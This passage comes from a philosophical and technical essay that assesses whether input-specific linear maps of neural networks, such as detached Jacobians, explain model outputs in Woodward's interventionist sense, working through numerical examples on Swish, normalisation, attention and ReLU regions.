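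The detached Jacobian likewise reproduces the output of a transformer with random weights. In both cases, the method allows so much freedom that success is guaranteed, and we learn little from it. The result for causal abstraction is more worrying in one respect, because the test already consists of interventions on the network. Intervening does not help if the researcher can choose any interpretation of the intervention afterwards. Sutter and colleagues discuss restricting the alignment map as one possible constraint, for example to linear functions, although they see no principled way to decide how complex the map may be. Another is to require success on new inputs. In their experiments, a map fitted on one set of names did badly on sentences with different names.

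Restricting the candidates may still leave more than one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could list all its circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. Each circuit had, on average, 535.8 consistent interpretations as a combination of logic gates. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, 159 ways of locating one or the other in the network passed every intervention test.

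When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. Language models are far larger than these networks and too large for such a search, so we cannot infer from these counts how many explanations a language model would have. But the results show that many conflicting accounts of the same network can pass the usual tests.

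Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that we may not need to pick one explanation of a network if several predict its behaviour and help people control it. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. This defence is harder to apply to the linear maps, because they make different predictions. Accepting both (3, 0) and (0, 2) as explanations of the product means accepting two different predictions of what happens when $x_1$ rises to 3.

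### What could justify one choice

Golden chooses which factors to freeze on the grounds that each operation contains a nonlinear term to freeze and a linear term to keep. For SwiGLU, this rule favours keeping $Zx$, which is linear. But $Wx$, the input to Swish, is also linear, and Golden keeps the corresponding factor when treating Swish on its own. The rule therefore leaves two candidates for the term to keep in SwiGLU.

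A stronger reason would be that the two factors have different roles. Attention is the best example, because freezing the attention weights lets an analyst study what information a head moves while holding fixed where that information comes from. The roles are less distinct in SwiGLU. Attention weights always lie between 0 and 1, whereas $\text{Swish}(u)$ is close to $u$ when $u$ is large and positive, so it can grow without limit, as $v$ can.

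*MambaLRP* (2024), which studies Mamba, a type of language model, gives a reason for the even split. Its method works backwards through the network to divide the output among the inputs. Without a correction, a product doubles the total, as when the pair (3, 2) gave 12 instead of 6. *MambaLRP* (2024) halves both coefficients rather than freezing one factor because halving better preserves the direction of the gradient. In the example, (1.5, 1) points in the same direction as (3, 2), so it correctly shows that a small change in $x_1$ affects the output more than an equal change in $x_2$, but it predicts only half of each effect.

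Arora and colleagues justify the even split by completeness, the requirement that the contributions add up to the output. Completeness rules out the pair (3, 2), but it does not favour (1.5, 1) over (3, 0) or (0, 2), whose contributions also add up to 6. Completeness is another form of exactness, so it cannot be used to choose between exact maps.

Experiments on the original model can provide better evidence. Arora and colleagues used their scores to pick out neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that matter for matching a verb to its subject, as in "The parents are". When they ran the original model with all but about 200 neurons set to their average values, it kept almost all of its preference for the correct verb. Their method generally did better on this test than integrated gradients, an older technique that averages ordinary derivatives over a series of intermediate values. These results support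 their combination of rules but do not show that the even split is better than freezing one factor.

Arras and colleagues compared rules more directly, on about 28,600 Wikipedia sentences per model. In each sentence, a noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb, and a good method should still give the subject a high score. One rule froze the attention weights, while the other split products evenly and let the weights vary. For Llama 3.2 1B, the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens in 69.0% of sentences with frozen weights and 88.4% with the even split. For GPT-2 small, frozen weights did slightly better, at 73.8% against 70.5%. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal. The test assumes that a model that chose the right verb relied on the subject, which is plausible but not certain. If it did, the best rule differs between models. The even split,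 which did better on Llama, is also the less exact rule, because it gives up exactness at the softmax.

The choice could also depend on the what-if question. Freezing $x_2$ gave the right answer about $x_1$ because $x_2$ stayed fixed in that question. Similarly, it makes sense to freeze $\text{Swish}(u)$ when asking what a SwiGLU unit would do if $v$ changed and $u$ did not. In a language model, however, $u$ and $v$ are both computed from the same vector, so changing a word in the prompt will usually change both.

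When there is no good reason to prefer one choice, an analyst can compute the matrices in several ways and keep only the findings common to all of them. For the prompt about the bridge out of Marin, the analyst would freeze $v$ instead of $\text{Swish}(u)$ and check whether words such as "highway" and "coast" still appear.

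## What interventionist accounts require of an explanation

One can deduce an outcome correctly without explaining it. In the mid-twentieth century, the philosopher Carl Hempel held that explaining an event means deducing it from a law of nature and a description of the circumstances, because the deduction shows that the event was to be expected. Wesley Salmon answered with a counterexample. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant. John Jones regularly takes them, so Jones does not become pregnant. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the pills are not the reason Jones does not become pregnant. Woodward, in *Explanation*, discusses a second case, which deduces a cause from its effect. One can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall.

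The problem with both deductions appears when we ask what would happen if something changed. If Jones stopped taking the pills, he would still not become pregnant. If someone altered the shadow with a second lamp, the pole would stay the same height. Woodward's account of explanation centers on such questions.

### What an intervention is

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, starts from the idea that a relationship is explanatory if someone could, in principle, use it to control the outcome. To make this precise, Woodward defines an intervention, which is an idealised experiment on a variable. A variable is anything that can take different values, such as a temperature or whether a patient takes a drug. Suppose that $X$ is whether a patient takes a drug and $Y$ is whether the patient recovers. Giving the drug is an intervention on $X$ if it meets four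 conditions:

1. It changes $X$, and nothing else is responsible for that change.
2. According to the claim under test, this change in $X$ changes $Y$.
3. It affects $Y$ only through $X$.
4. It does not correlate with other causes of $Y$.

A trial breaks the third condition if patients recover because receiving treatment makes them hopeful. It breaks the fourth if the experimenters give the drug to the healthiest patients. Both conditions allow the drug to work through intermediate steps, such as killing a bacterium, because these lie on the route from $X$ to $Y$.

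Woodward's main example is a barometer. Falling air pressure lowers the barometer's reading and also brings storms, so a low reading is a good sign of a storm. If someone instead chose each reading with a random number generator and nailed the needle there, the readings would no longer depend on air pressure, and their correlation with storms would disappear. The reading therefore neither causes nor explains the storm.

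The sentence "if the barometer reading were lower, there would be a storm" is true if we imagine the reading falling in the usual way, but false if we imagine someone pushing the needle down. Woodward holds that explanations depend on the second interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* applies the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for this difference to this kind of case. The probability of a storm given a low reading, $P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low})$, is higher than the ordinary probability of a storm. But the probability when an intervention sets the reading low, $P(\text{storm} \mid \text{do}(\text{low}))$, is the same as the ordinary probability.

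Nobody has to be able to carry out the intervention. The Moon's gravity causes the tides, although there may be no physical way to change its pull without also disturbing the tides by another route. Newton's theory still determines what would happen to the tides if only the pull changed. A more serious worry is that the definition is circular, since phrases such as "only through $X$" already refer to causes. Woodward accepts that the account does not reduce causation to something else. But the conditions concern causal relationships other than the one between $X$ and $Y$, so experimenters can check them without already knowing whether $X$ causes $Y$, as they do whenever they discover a new cause.

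The effect of an intervention can also depend on which other variables one holds fixed. Suppose that $Z = 2X$ and $Y = 3Z - 6X$. Raising $X$ by 1 raises $Z$ by 2, which adds 6 to $Y$, while the direct route from $X$ to $Y$ subtracts 6. $Y$ does not change, so $X$ is not a total cause of $Y$. But if a second intervention holds $Z$ fixed, raising $X$ by 1 lowers $Y$ by 6, so $X$ is still a direct cause of $Y$.

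### Why invariance replaces laws

When a gas in a sealed, rigid container is heated from 300 to 330 kelvin, its pressure rises by a tenth. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates the pressure $P$ and volume $V$ of a fixed quantity of gas to its temperature $T$. We can use it to deduce the new pressure, as Hempel required of an explanation, and to work out what the pressure would have been at 360 kelvin or in a container half the size. Woodward calls questions about such alternatives "what-if-things-had-been-different questions" and argues that the law explains the pressure because it lets us answer them.

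The relationship between a gas's pressure, volume and temperature could not explain the gas's behaviour if it broke down whenever someone changed the temperature. The relationship has to keep holding under the change, a property Woodward calls invariance. A generalisation can be invariant under some changes and not others, and Woodward cares most about interventions on the variables that appear in the generalisation.

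Invariance under other changes is common. Suppose all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 were dimes. This would still have been true if Mars had been somewhere else or the air pressure in Paris had been higher. But putting a penny in the pocket would not have turned it into a dime, so being in the pocket does not explain why any of the coins is a dime.

Some generalisations explain without being laws. Woodward borrows an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who imagined a driver measuring how a car's top speed on a flat, dry road depends on the position of the accelerator pedal. The resulting formula is not a law of nature, and it would fail on a hill, in a headwind or after a change of spark plugs. But within its limits, pressing the pedal further makes the car go faster by the predicted amount, so the formula and the pedal's position explain the speed. Conversely,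 it is a law that no object can accelerate from below the speed of light to above it, but Woodward denies that this law explains why a particular particle is slower than light, because it does not identify any change that would have made the particle faster.

Woodward concludes that a generalisation explains something only if it is invariant under at least one intervention on its own variables, and that generalisations that meet this threshold can differ in how deeply they explain. The pedal formula meets the threshold, but its explanations are shallow compared with those that draw on thermodynamics and the mechanics of the engine.

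### The canonical form and testing interventions

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give explanations a canonical form:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&X_1 = x_1,\ \ldots,\ X_n = x_n\\
&Y = g(X_1, \ldots, X_n)\\
&\text{Therefore } Y = y = g(x_1, \ldots, x_n)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line gives the actual values of the variables that the explanation cites. The second is the explanatory generalisation, which relates those variables to the outcome $Y$. The third is the outcome to be explained.

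An explanation of this form must meet two conditions. The values must be at least approximately true of the system, and the generalisation must be invariant under testing interventions. A testing intervention changes the cited variables to new values $x_1', \ldots, x_n'$ for which $g$ gives a different outcome $y'$. The generalisation is invariant under that intervention if the system would in fact produce $y'$.

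Their example is a plant whose height depends on the water $X_1$ and the fertiliser $X_2$ that it receives:

$$Y = a_1 X_1 + a_2 X_2 + U,$$

where $U$ stands for unknown sources of error. Suppose that each extra litre of water adds 2 centimetres and each extra spoonful of fertiliser adds 3. The formula then predicts that two more litres and one more spoonful would have made the plant 7 centimetres taller. If that is roughly right, the formula helps to explain the plant's height. It does not have to be exact, and it may fail for other plants of the same kind.

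How someone changes a variable can also matter. A high-pressure hose may damage the plant, in which case the watering also affects height through the damage and is not an intervention on the amount of water. Pouring the whole season's water on the plant on the last day would not produce the predicted growth either. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest replacing the total with the amount of water in each week, which would give a formula that holds for more ways of watering.

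### Why correct answers at scattered values are not enough

So far, a generalisation has needed only some testing interventions under which it is invariant. Hitchcock and Woodward construct a case that meets this condition and, in their view, still explains nothing. According to Galileo's law of free fall, the height $h$ from which an object falls and the time $t$ that it takes to land satisfy $h = at^2$, where $a$ is about 4.9 on Earth if we measure in metres and seconds. They doctor the law by adding a product:

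$$h + (h - h_0)(h - h_1)\cdots(h - h_n) = at^2$$

Here $h_0$ is the height from which the object actually fell, and $h_1$ to $h_n$ are other heights. At each height from $h_0$ to $h_n$, one of the brackets is zero, so the product is zero and the formula agrees with Galileo's law. At heights not on this list, the product can be very large.

Suppose that the object fell from 10 metres and the other chosen heights are 20 and 30 metres. The two formulas then give these times:

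| Height (m) | Galileo's law (s) | Doctored law (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.36 | no solution |
| 10 (actual) | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 11 | 1.50 | 6.09 |
| 15 | 1.75 | 8.92 |
| 20 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| 25 | 2.26 | no solution |
| 30 | 2.47 | 2.47 |

The doctored law is exact for the actual fall, and it correctly predicts the effect of raising the object to 20 or 30 metres. But if the object is raised by one metre, the predicted time is about four times too long, and if it is lowered by one metre, the equation has no real solution for the time. Hitchcock and Woodward compare the doctored law to a broken watch, which shows the right time twice a day. Adding more heights to the list would produce more correct answers, but the formula would still fail at heights between them.

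They therefore propose that an explanatory generalisation must be invariant under all testing interventions that change the variables to values within some neighbourhood of the actual ones. This can be called the neighbourhood requirement. Galileo's law meets it, unlike the doctored law.

The requirement does not fix the size of the neighbourhood, and a formula that is only approximately right can meet it. For example, a straight-line rule could replace Galileo's law, starting at 1.43 seconds for 10 metres and adding 0.07 seconds for each further metre. It gives 1.50 seconds at 11 metres, which is correct to two decimal places, but 3.53 seconds at 40 metres, where the true time is 2.86. By Hitchcock and Woodward's standard, this rule would still explain something, though shallowly, because it holds only for a limited range. The doctored law would not explain anything, even though it is exact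 at three heights.

The requirement also presupposes that some values are closer to the actual one than others, which is obvious for heights. For a variable with only two values, such as whether a switch is on, the only possible test is to change one value to the other. If a variable has many separate values with no natural order, someone has to decide which ones count as near before applying the requirement.

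### What makes an explanation deeper

Hitchcock and Woodward call one explanatory generalisation deeper than another if it lets us answer a wider range of what-if questions about the same system. They treat how widely it applies to other systems as a separate matter. A generalisation can improve on another by giving more accurate answers within the same range or by holding over a wider range. Special relativity improves on Newton's mechanics in both ways, since it is slightly more accurate for slow objects and holds for fast ones too.

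The improvement that they consider perhaps the most fundamental is to turn a background condition into an explicit variable. Galileo's law does not mention the planet on which the object falls. Newton's laws do, because for heights that are small compared with the planet's radius they imply

$$h = \frac{GM}{2R^2}\, t^2,$$

where $M$ is the planet's mass, $R$ is its radius and $G$ is the gravitational constant. With the Earth's values, the fraction is about 4.9 and the formula becomes Galileo's law. With those of Mars, a fall from 10 metres takes 2.32 seconds instead of 1.43. If the Earth had twice its mass and the same radius, the fall would take 1.01 seconds.

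In Galileo's law of falling bodies, the Earth's mass is a background condition, so the law stops being true if that mass doubles. Newton's laws make the dependence of fall time on the Earth's mass explicit. Doubling the mass is then an intervention on a variable, and the formula gives the new time. Newton's laws also explain Galileo's law by showing what its truth depends on.

Hitchcock and Woodward argue that stating a background condition in a law is not the same as including it as a variable. For example, we could amend the law to say that if an object falls on a planet with exactly the Earth's mass and radius, then $h = 4.9t^2$. The amended law has fewer exceptions than the original, but we can't use it to work out what would happen with a different mass or radius.

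A deeper explanation can be less accurate. A theory of plant growth that covered many more influences than water and fertiliser might fit the heights of particular plants less well than the simple formula. Hitchcock and Woodward see the same contrast in economics, where older studies of particular institutions are often accurate but shallow, while modern theories of industry are more illuminating but leave out the details of individual firms.

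### Imbert on relevance

Imbert (2013), in *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability*, objects that measuring an explanation's depth by the what-if questions it answers rewards irrelevant information. Imbert's example is Kepler's second law, under which the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

One explanation uses the general theorem that a planet's angular momentum about the Sun changes only if a force has a sideways component, which produces a torque, or turning effect. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out area at a rate proportional to this angular momentum. The Sun's gravity pulls straight along the line, so there is no torque and the rate stays constant. The same theorem lets us calculate how the rate would change if there were other planets or sideways forces.

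The other explanation is Newton's geometrical one. Suppose a planet travels from point A to point B in a short time. Without any force, it would then travel the same distance again, to c, and the triangles SAB and SBc, where S is the Sun, would have equal areas. The Sun's pull shifts the end point from c to C, parallel to SB. This leaves the area unchanged, because SBc and SBC have the same base and height. The argument requires the pull to change the planet's motion towards the Sun, but not by any particular amount. Kepler's law would still hold if the quantitative part of Newton's second law, which relates the size of a force to the acceleration, were false.

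Neither explanation is deeper by Woodward's measure, because each lets us answer questions that the other does not. Imbert considers Newton's argument better because it omits a quantity that makes no difference to the outcome, and proposes measuring depth by the range of circumstances in which an explanation shows that the outcome would still have occurred. Michael Strevens's account has a similar aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes it as starting with the physical influences on an event, such as the breaking of a window, and removing every detail that isn't needed to deduce the event.

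A defender of Woodward can accept much of this. Woodward's account already gives a reason to leave out a variable if the outcome would be the same at all its values. Imbert concedes that the new measure cannot be used alone, because the best explanation of any fact would then be the fact itself, and also grants that explanations with a wide range of invariance are more useful for control. The disagreement is about which of two good explanations is deeper. An explanation whose premises hold only in the exact circumstances that occurred would be very shallow by Imbert's measure as well as Woodward's.

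### Franklin-Hall on the choice of variables

Woodward's tests apply only after someone has chosen the variables. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that his account offers no good way to choose them. In the paper's example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. Most people would say that it pecked because the target was red, and that "because it was scarlet" is too specific. Woodward has defended this judgement with the principle of proportionality, that different values of the cause should match different values of the effect.

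Franklin-Hall replies that the principle does not favour red. A variable with the two values scarlet and cyan also matches the pigeon's behaviour perfectly, because the pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan. Requiring the variable to cover all the possibilities would rule this one out. But the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum, so the requirement favours a variable whose two values are "red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation" and "none of these".

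Preferring relationships that hold in a wide range of background conditions does not help, because one can build those conditions into the variable. For example, the variable can include the light that the pigeon needs to see red but not to be tickled. With all such conditions included, the variable has one value in every complete situation in which the pigeon would peck and the other in every situation in which it would not. This variable does as well as possible by every standard considered so far, yet it hardly narrows down what made this pigeon peck.

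Franklin-Hall considers two remedies. One is to allow only natural properties, but philosophers would probably have to rely on existing science to identify them. The other, which comes from John Campbell, is to prefer variables that people can control. Strevens's account contains a third, which requires the different ways of producing an effect to be close to one another in their underlying physics. This stops us from treating thrown rocks and sonic booms as a single cause of broken windows, and it would presumably separate tickling from red light. All three remedies add something to interventionism, which supports Franklin-Hall's claim that the original account is incomplete. But the objection leaves the basic test intact, because a relationship that fails under interventions on its own variables would still fail under any rule for choosing variables.

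### Whether ranges of invariance can be compared

Another doubt is about what it means for one generalisation to be invariant under a wider range of interventions than another. *Invariance and Explanatory Depth*, a conference abstract from 2012, argues that counting interventions cannot show which range is wider. If moving a car's gear lever to third puts the car in third gear, then so do infinitely many slightly different movements of the driver's hand. Every explanatory generalisation would therefore be invariant under infinitely many interventions, and all would be equally deep. The abstract also rejects comparing interventions by their importance or variety. It describes two generalisations about why water in a freezer is frozen, and argues that one gives the deeper explanation because the cause it cites is proportional to the effect, even though it does no better by these measures.

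Woodward treats one range as wider than another if it contains the other and more. This comparison doesn't require counting, so it works even when both ranges are infinite. For example, the heights between 1 and 100 metres include all those between 1 and 10. Similarly, the van der Waals equation, a refinement of the ideal gas law, holds wherever the simpler law does and also in some dense gases, where the size of the molecules and the attraction between them matter.

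Woodward acknowledges that many ranges overlap without either containing the other, and in these cases he turns to the changes that matter most in a particular field. Economists, for instance, ask whether the link between inflation and unemployment would survive once people came to expect a government's policy, not whether it would survive brain surgery on the whole population. The freezer example may be a problem for this kind of comparison, but it does not affect comparisons where one range contains the other. It does not affect the threshold either, since testing whether a generalisation fails near the actual values does not require ranking it against any other.

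### Explaining a single event

People often explain an event without mentioning any generalisation. Michael Scriven's example was explaining that an inkwell tipped over because someone's knee hit the desk. Hempel replied that anyone who offers this explanation implicitly claims that there is a law about knees and inkwells. Critics found this implausible, because people understand such explanations without having the concept of a law.

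Woodward mostly sets single events aside in his 2000 paper, but he discusses them in a footnote. He argues that "The short circuit caused the fire" is explanatory, even though it is not a deduction, because it answers a what-if question by implying that there would have been no fire without the short circuit. Franklin-Hall sets out the minimum that Woodward's later work requires. There must be a true causal relationship under which changing the cause from one value to another changes the effect, and the cause must actually have had the first value. For example, suppose Andrew sneezes in direct sunlight. To explain one of his sneezes, it is enough that he was in the sun and that moving him out of it would have made a difference, even if most people do not react this way.

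One contrast can thus be enough, but an explanation with only one is shallow. Hitchcock and Woodward make this point against David Lewis, who held that explaining an event means giving information about its causes. Suppose the electric charge on a wire causes a field of a certain strength nearby. From this we know that the field would have been different without that particular charge. Coulomb's law explains the same field more deeply because it gives the field strength for every amount of charge.

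Sometimes even the single contrast appears only when one holds other things fixed. Suppose one gunman shoots and kills a victim, while a second stands ready to shoot if the first does not. The victim would have died without the first shot, so the death does not depend on it in the ordinary way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulability, interventionists can deal with this by holding the second gunman at his actual behaviour, which was not to shoot, and changing what the first does. The victim then lives if the first does not shoot. Geneticists use the same procedure when a backup gene takes over from one they have switched off. Holding a variable at its actual value is therefore a legitimate way to find the cause of a single event, provided one still changes something else and gets the result right.

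Explaining a single event requires less than explaining a regularity, because the generalisation may apply to only one person or one plant and may have a narrow range. But it still requires some invariance. Hitchcock and Woodward's neighbourhood requirement covers single events, since they introduced it to deal with the fall of one object from one height. The doctored law gives the right time for that fall, but they deny that it explains why the fall took that long.

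By these standards, an input-specific linear map explains a neural network's output only if it correctly predicts how the output changes under interventions on the variables it cites. These predictions must be at least approximately correct throughout some neighbourhood of the variables' actual values. For the explanation to be deep, the map must also include as variables the conditions that it otherwise holds fixed.

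## What the map predicts when the input changes

An explanation based on Golden's map can take the canonical form that Hitchcock and Woodward describe. It derives the model's output $y^*$ from the embeddings $x^*$ of one prompt and the generalisation "output = fixed matrix times input". The first condition for such an explanation is that the embeddings had the cited values, which they did. The second is that the generalisation keeps holding when someone changes the embeddings.

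Interventions are unusually easy in a neural network, because an analyst can set an embedding to any value, rerun the model and see the result without worrying about outside causes. Changing an embedding usually changes the attention weights, gates and normalisation denominators too, but it is still an intervention, because these factors are part of how the embedding affects the output. The map's prediction is therefore still wrong if it fails because the attention weights changed. Holding those factors fixed would be a further intervention, which would answer a different what-if question.

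### Very small changes

At an input of 1, a Swish unit outputs 0.7311. Its frozen slope is also 0.7311, and its true slope is 0.9277. Each slope gives a rule for predicting the output at another input $x$. The frozen map gives $0.7311x$. The tangent line gives $0.7311 + 0.9277(x - 1)$, which starts from the actual output and uses the ordinary Jacobian to predict the change.

| Input | Frozen map | Tangent line | True output |
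|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1.01 | 0.738 | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| 1.1 | 0.804 | 0.824 | 0.825 |
| 2 | 1.462 | 1.659 | 1.762 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.197 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.731 | −1.124 | −0.269 |

Raising the input to 1.1 raises the output by 0.094. The tangent line predicts a rise of 0.093 and the frozen map a rise of 0.073, which is 22% too small. With a smaller step, to 1.01, the tangent line's error almost disappears, but the frozen map's prediction is still 21% too small. Even smaller steps don't remove this error, because the frozen map's slope is about 21% smaller than the function's slope at the starting input.

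A what-if question is about how the outcome would have differed, so the fair comparison is between the predicted change and the true one. The predicted output of 0.804 is only 2.6% below the true output of 0.825, but approximate accuracy in the output is too weak a test. For small enough steps, a rule that always predicts 0.731 would also pass, as would a similar constant rule for any continuous function.

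The frozen map can even get the direction of the output's change wrong. At an input of −2, the Swish unit outputs −0.238. Raising the input to −1.9 lowers the output to −0.247, but the frozen map predicts a rise to −0.226. The frozen slope is the sigmoid of the input, which is always positive, while Swish slopes downwards below about −1.28.

For a whole model, let $\delta$ be a very small change to the embeddings. The output changes by approximately $J\delta$, where $J$ is the ordinary Jacobian, while the frozen map predicts $J^+\delta$. The prediction is therefore wrong whenever $J\delta$ and $J^+\delta$ differ. Golden states that the map is accurate only at $x^*$ and attributes this to the model's strong nonlinearity around that point. Curvature explains why a tangent line becomes inaccurate as the change grows, but the frozen map is wrong even for very small changes, because freezing drops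 the part of the derivative that comes from the changing multiplier.

The ordinary Jacobian, by contrast, is right about very small changes, but multiplying it by the input doesn't give the output. An analyst can get both by adding a constant, so we have to choose between reconstruction and correct slopes only if we insist on the form "matrix times input". For the Swish unit, the tangent line at 1 is $0.9277x - 0.1966$, which gives the correct output, 0.7311, and the correct slope at that point. But the constant does not belong to any input. For the prompt about the bridge out of Marin, it would have to make up a large difference, which the analyst could not assign to "bridge", "Marin" or any other token.

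### Larger continuous changes

At an input of 2, both rules underestimate the output, and the tangent line is closer. At −1, both are badly wrong, but the frozen map is closer. So the ordinary Jacobian's accuracy for very small changes does not guarantee that it will do better than the frozen map on large ones.

The frozen map is exact at an input of zero. Its slope at 1 is the output divided by the input, which is also the average slope of Swish between 0 and 1, so it gives the exact effect of removing the input. Between the two points it is wrong again, as at 0.5, where it gives 0.366 and the true output is 0.311. Hitchcock and Woodward's doctored law of free fall is similarly exact at some heights and wrong between them, although the frozen map's errors are much milder.

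The tangent line is accurate over some range, but one cannot determine how wide that range is from the derivative alone. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider someone who knows only a function's output and gradient at one point. They prove, for tabular data, that if the function could be any differentiable function, this person can infer nothing from the gradient about its predictions elsewhere. The gradient becomes informative if the person also knows that the function's gradients and curvature are low. Someone with access to an open language model can run it on other inputs, but the evidence about those inputs then comes from running the model rather than from the derivative.

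The frozen map fails more clearly with normalisation. As before, the vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of 3.536 and becomes (0.849, 1.131). Doubling it to (6, 8) also doubles the root mean square, so the true output stays the same. The frozen map still divides by 3.536 and predicts (1.697, 2.263), twice the true output. The ordinary Jacobian correctly predicts no change.

Suppose only the first entry changes, from 3 to 3.1. The output becomes (0.866, 1.118). The second output falls because the input vector is longer, so the layer divides both entries by a larger number. The frozen map predicts (0.877, 1.131), with no change in the second output. An analyst who relied on the map would wrongly conclude that the second output does not depend on the first input.

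The error also appears in a whole model. If someone doubled every embedding in a prompt, Golden's map would predict that every next-token score doubles. A Llama model normalises its final vector before computing these scores, so they cannot all double.

### ReLU networks hold a map throughout a region

Bias-free ReLU networks do not force a choice between reconstruction and correct slopes, since their true derivative also reconstructs the output. They also meet the neighbourhood requirement, because one matrix gives the exact output for every input in a region. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, show how to calculate the distance from an input to the nearest edge of its region:

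$$\min_j \frac{|z_j|}{\lVert \nabla z_j \rVert}$$

Here $z_j$ is unit $j$'s value before ReLU, and $\nabla z_j$ is its gradient with respect to the network's input. The ratio is the shortest distance the input would have to move to switch that unit on or off.

In the small network from earlier, the two units receive −3 and 3 at the input (1, 2). Their derivatives are (1, −2) and (1, 1), with lengths 2.236 and 1.414, so the distances to the boundaries where the units switch on or off are 3/2.236 = 1.34 and 3/1.414 = 2.12. The row (2, 2) therefore gives the exact output for every input within 1.34 of (1, 2). The regions are convex, so if two inputs switch on the same units, the same matrix applies at every point on the straight line between them.

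The regions may be small. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that in a newly initialised network, the average distance to the nearest boundary is at least a constant divided by the number of neurons. In its experiments, the distance stayed roughly constant during training. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023) gives an upper bound of the same form, so the distance shrinks as networks get larger. Lee and colleagues call the derivatives of deep networks "inherently unstable" for similar reasons, and propose a training method that enlarges the regions.

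The neighbourhood requirement sets no minimum size, so the matrix of a bias-free ReLU network still explains the network's output, though shallowly if the region where the matrix applies is small. The detached Jacobian of a transformer generally has no such region.

### Replacing one token with another

Golden replies that neighbourhoods matter less for language models, which receive only the embeddings of actual tokens, and says there is "not an obvious need" to explore vectors that do not represent words. A user cannot type a word one hundredth of the way from "Marin" to "Brooklyn", and tokens have no obvious order that would place some close to others.

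The reply is reasonable for the embeddings but weaker for the vectors inside the model, which Golden also studies. The vector that reaches a middle layer depends on all the text up to that point, so it can take far more values than a token's embedding. Researchers also often insert vectors that no text would produce, as Golden does in a steering experiment.

Even for embeddings, the reply only changes which interventions we need. If only tokens count, the relevant interventions are token swaps. The prompt about the bridge has seven tokens after the beginning-of-text token, and Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, so there are about 900,000 ways to swap a single token.

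Suppose someone replaces token $i$, with embedding $x_i^*$, by a token with embedding $x_i'$. If we keep the old matrices, the map predicts

$$\hat{y} = y^* + J_i^+(x^*)\,(x_i' - x_i^*).$$

The map leaves the other tokens' contributions unchanged. In the model, however, the new token can change the attention weights from later positions to every token before them, as well as the gates and denominators in every layer.

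The map can mispredict the output of even a single attention head. Suppose the head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their values are 5 and 10. Its output is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6. Replacing the first token changes its value to 4 and both weights to 0.5, so the true output rises to 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. The map keeps the old weights, so it predicts a fall to 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2.

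Swapping one token for another is also a large change. If two embeddings have the same length and are at right angles, the distance between them is 1.41 times that length. Considering only real tokens therefore rules out the very small changes, where the frozen map is reliably wrong. It leaves large changes, where the map's accuracy is unknown until someone tests it.

### A new matrix for every input

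If the analyst computes new matrices for every prompt, as Golden requires, the generalisation is no longer "output = fixed matrix times input". It is

$$\text{output} = A(x) \cdot x,$$

where $A(x)$ stands for the matrices at input $x$. This holds for every prompt, so it is invariant under every token swap. But it has this property only because $A(x) \cdot x$ is another way of writing the network's own function, $f(x)$. As the Brooklyn example showed, finding $A(x)$ for a new prompt means running the model, which already gives the answer.

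The function $f$ itself passes the interventionist test, since it determines what the output would have been for any other prompt. This is a reason to treat the network's weights as part of a possible explanation, but it does not show that writing the function as $A(x) \cdot x$ adds anything. The new form would help if $A(x)$ changed less than the output does, or if there were an easier way to find $A(x)$ than running the model.

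Some networks do have this advantage. In a ReLU network, $A(x)$ is constant within each region, and in the networks that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained, it changes slowly. Their training penalises any gap between the coefficients and the true derivative. When the features are the inputs themselves, this gap is the part of the derivative that freezing $A(x)$ leaves out.

Parts of a transformer may also follow a rule that does not need to be recomputed for each input. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found that about three quarters of what a layer adds to the residual stream is a fixed linear map of the vector it received. Because this map could be wrong about a new prompt, its success on new prompts is informative. The detached Jacobian's reconstruction does not face this test, since the analyst recomputes the Jacobian for each prompt and the reconstruction therefore cannot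 fail.

One can also collect the maps for many inputs and study them together. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that represents a ReLU network exactly on any input by listing every linear region, but this is generally infeasible even for small networks. A sample of inputs can be enough for some purposes. In *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology*, Golden, Sandler and York (2025) averaged the Jacobians of a network trained on simulated genetic data and recovered the true effects of individual genes. That network used ReLU-type activations without biases, so its Jacobians were true derivatives. The result does not show that averages of detached Jacobians would give correct effects for a language model.

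### Steering with a matrix from another prompt

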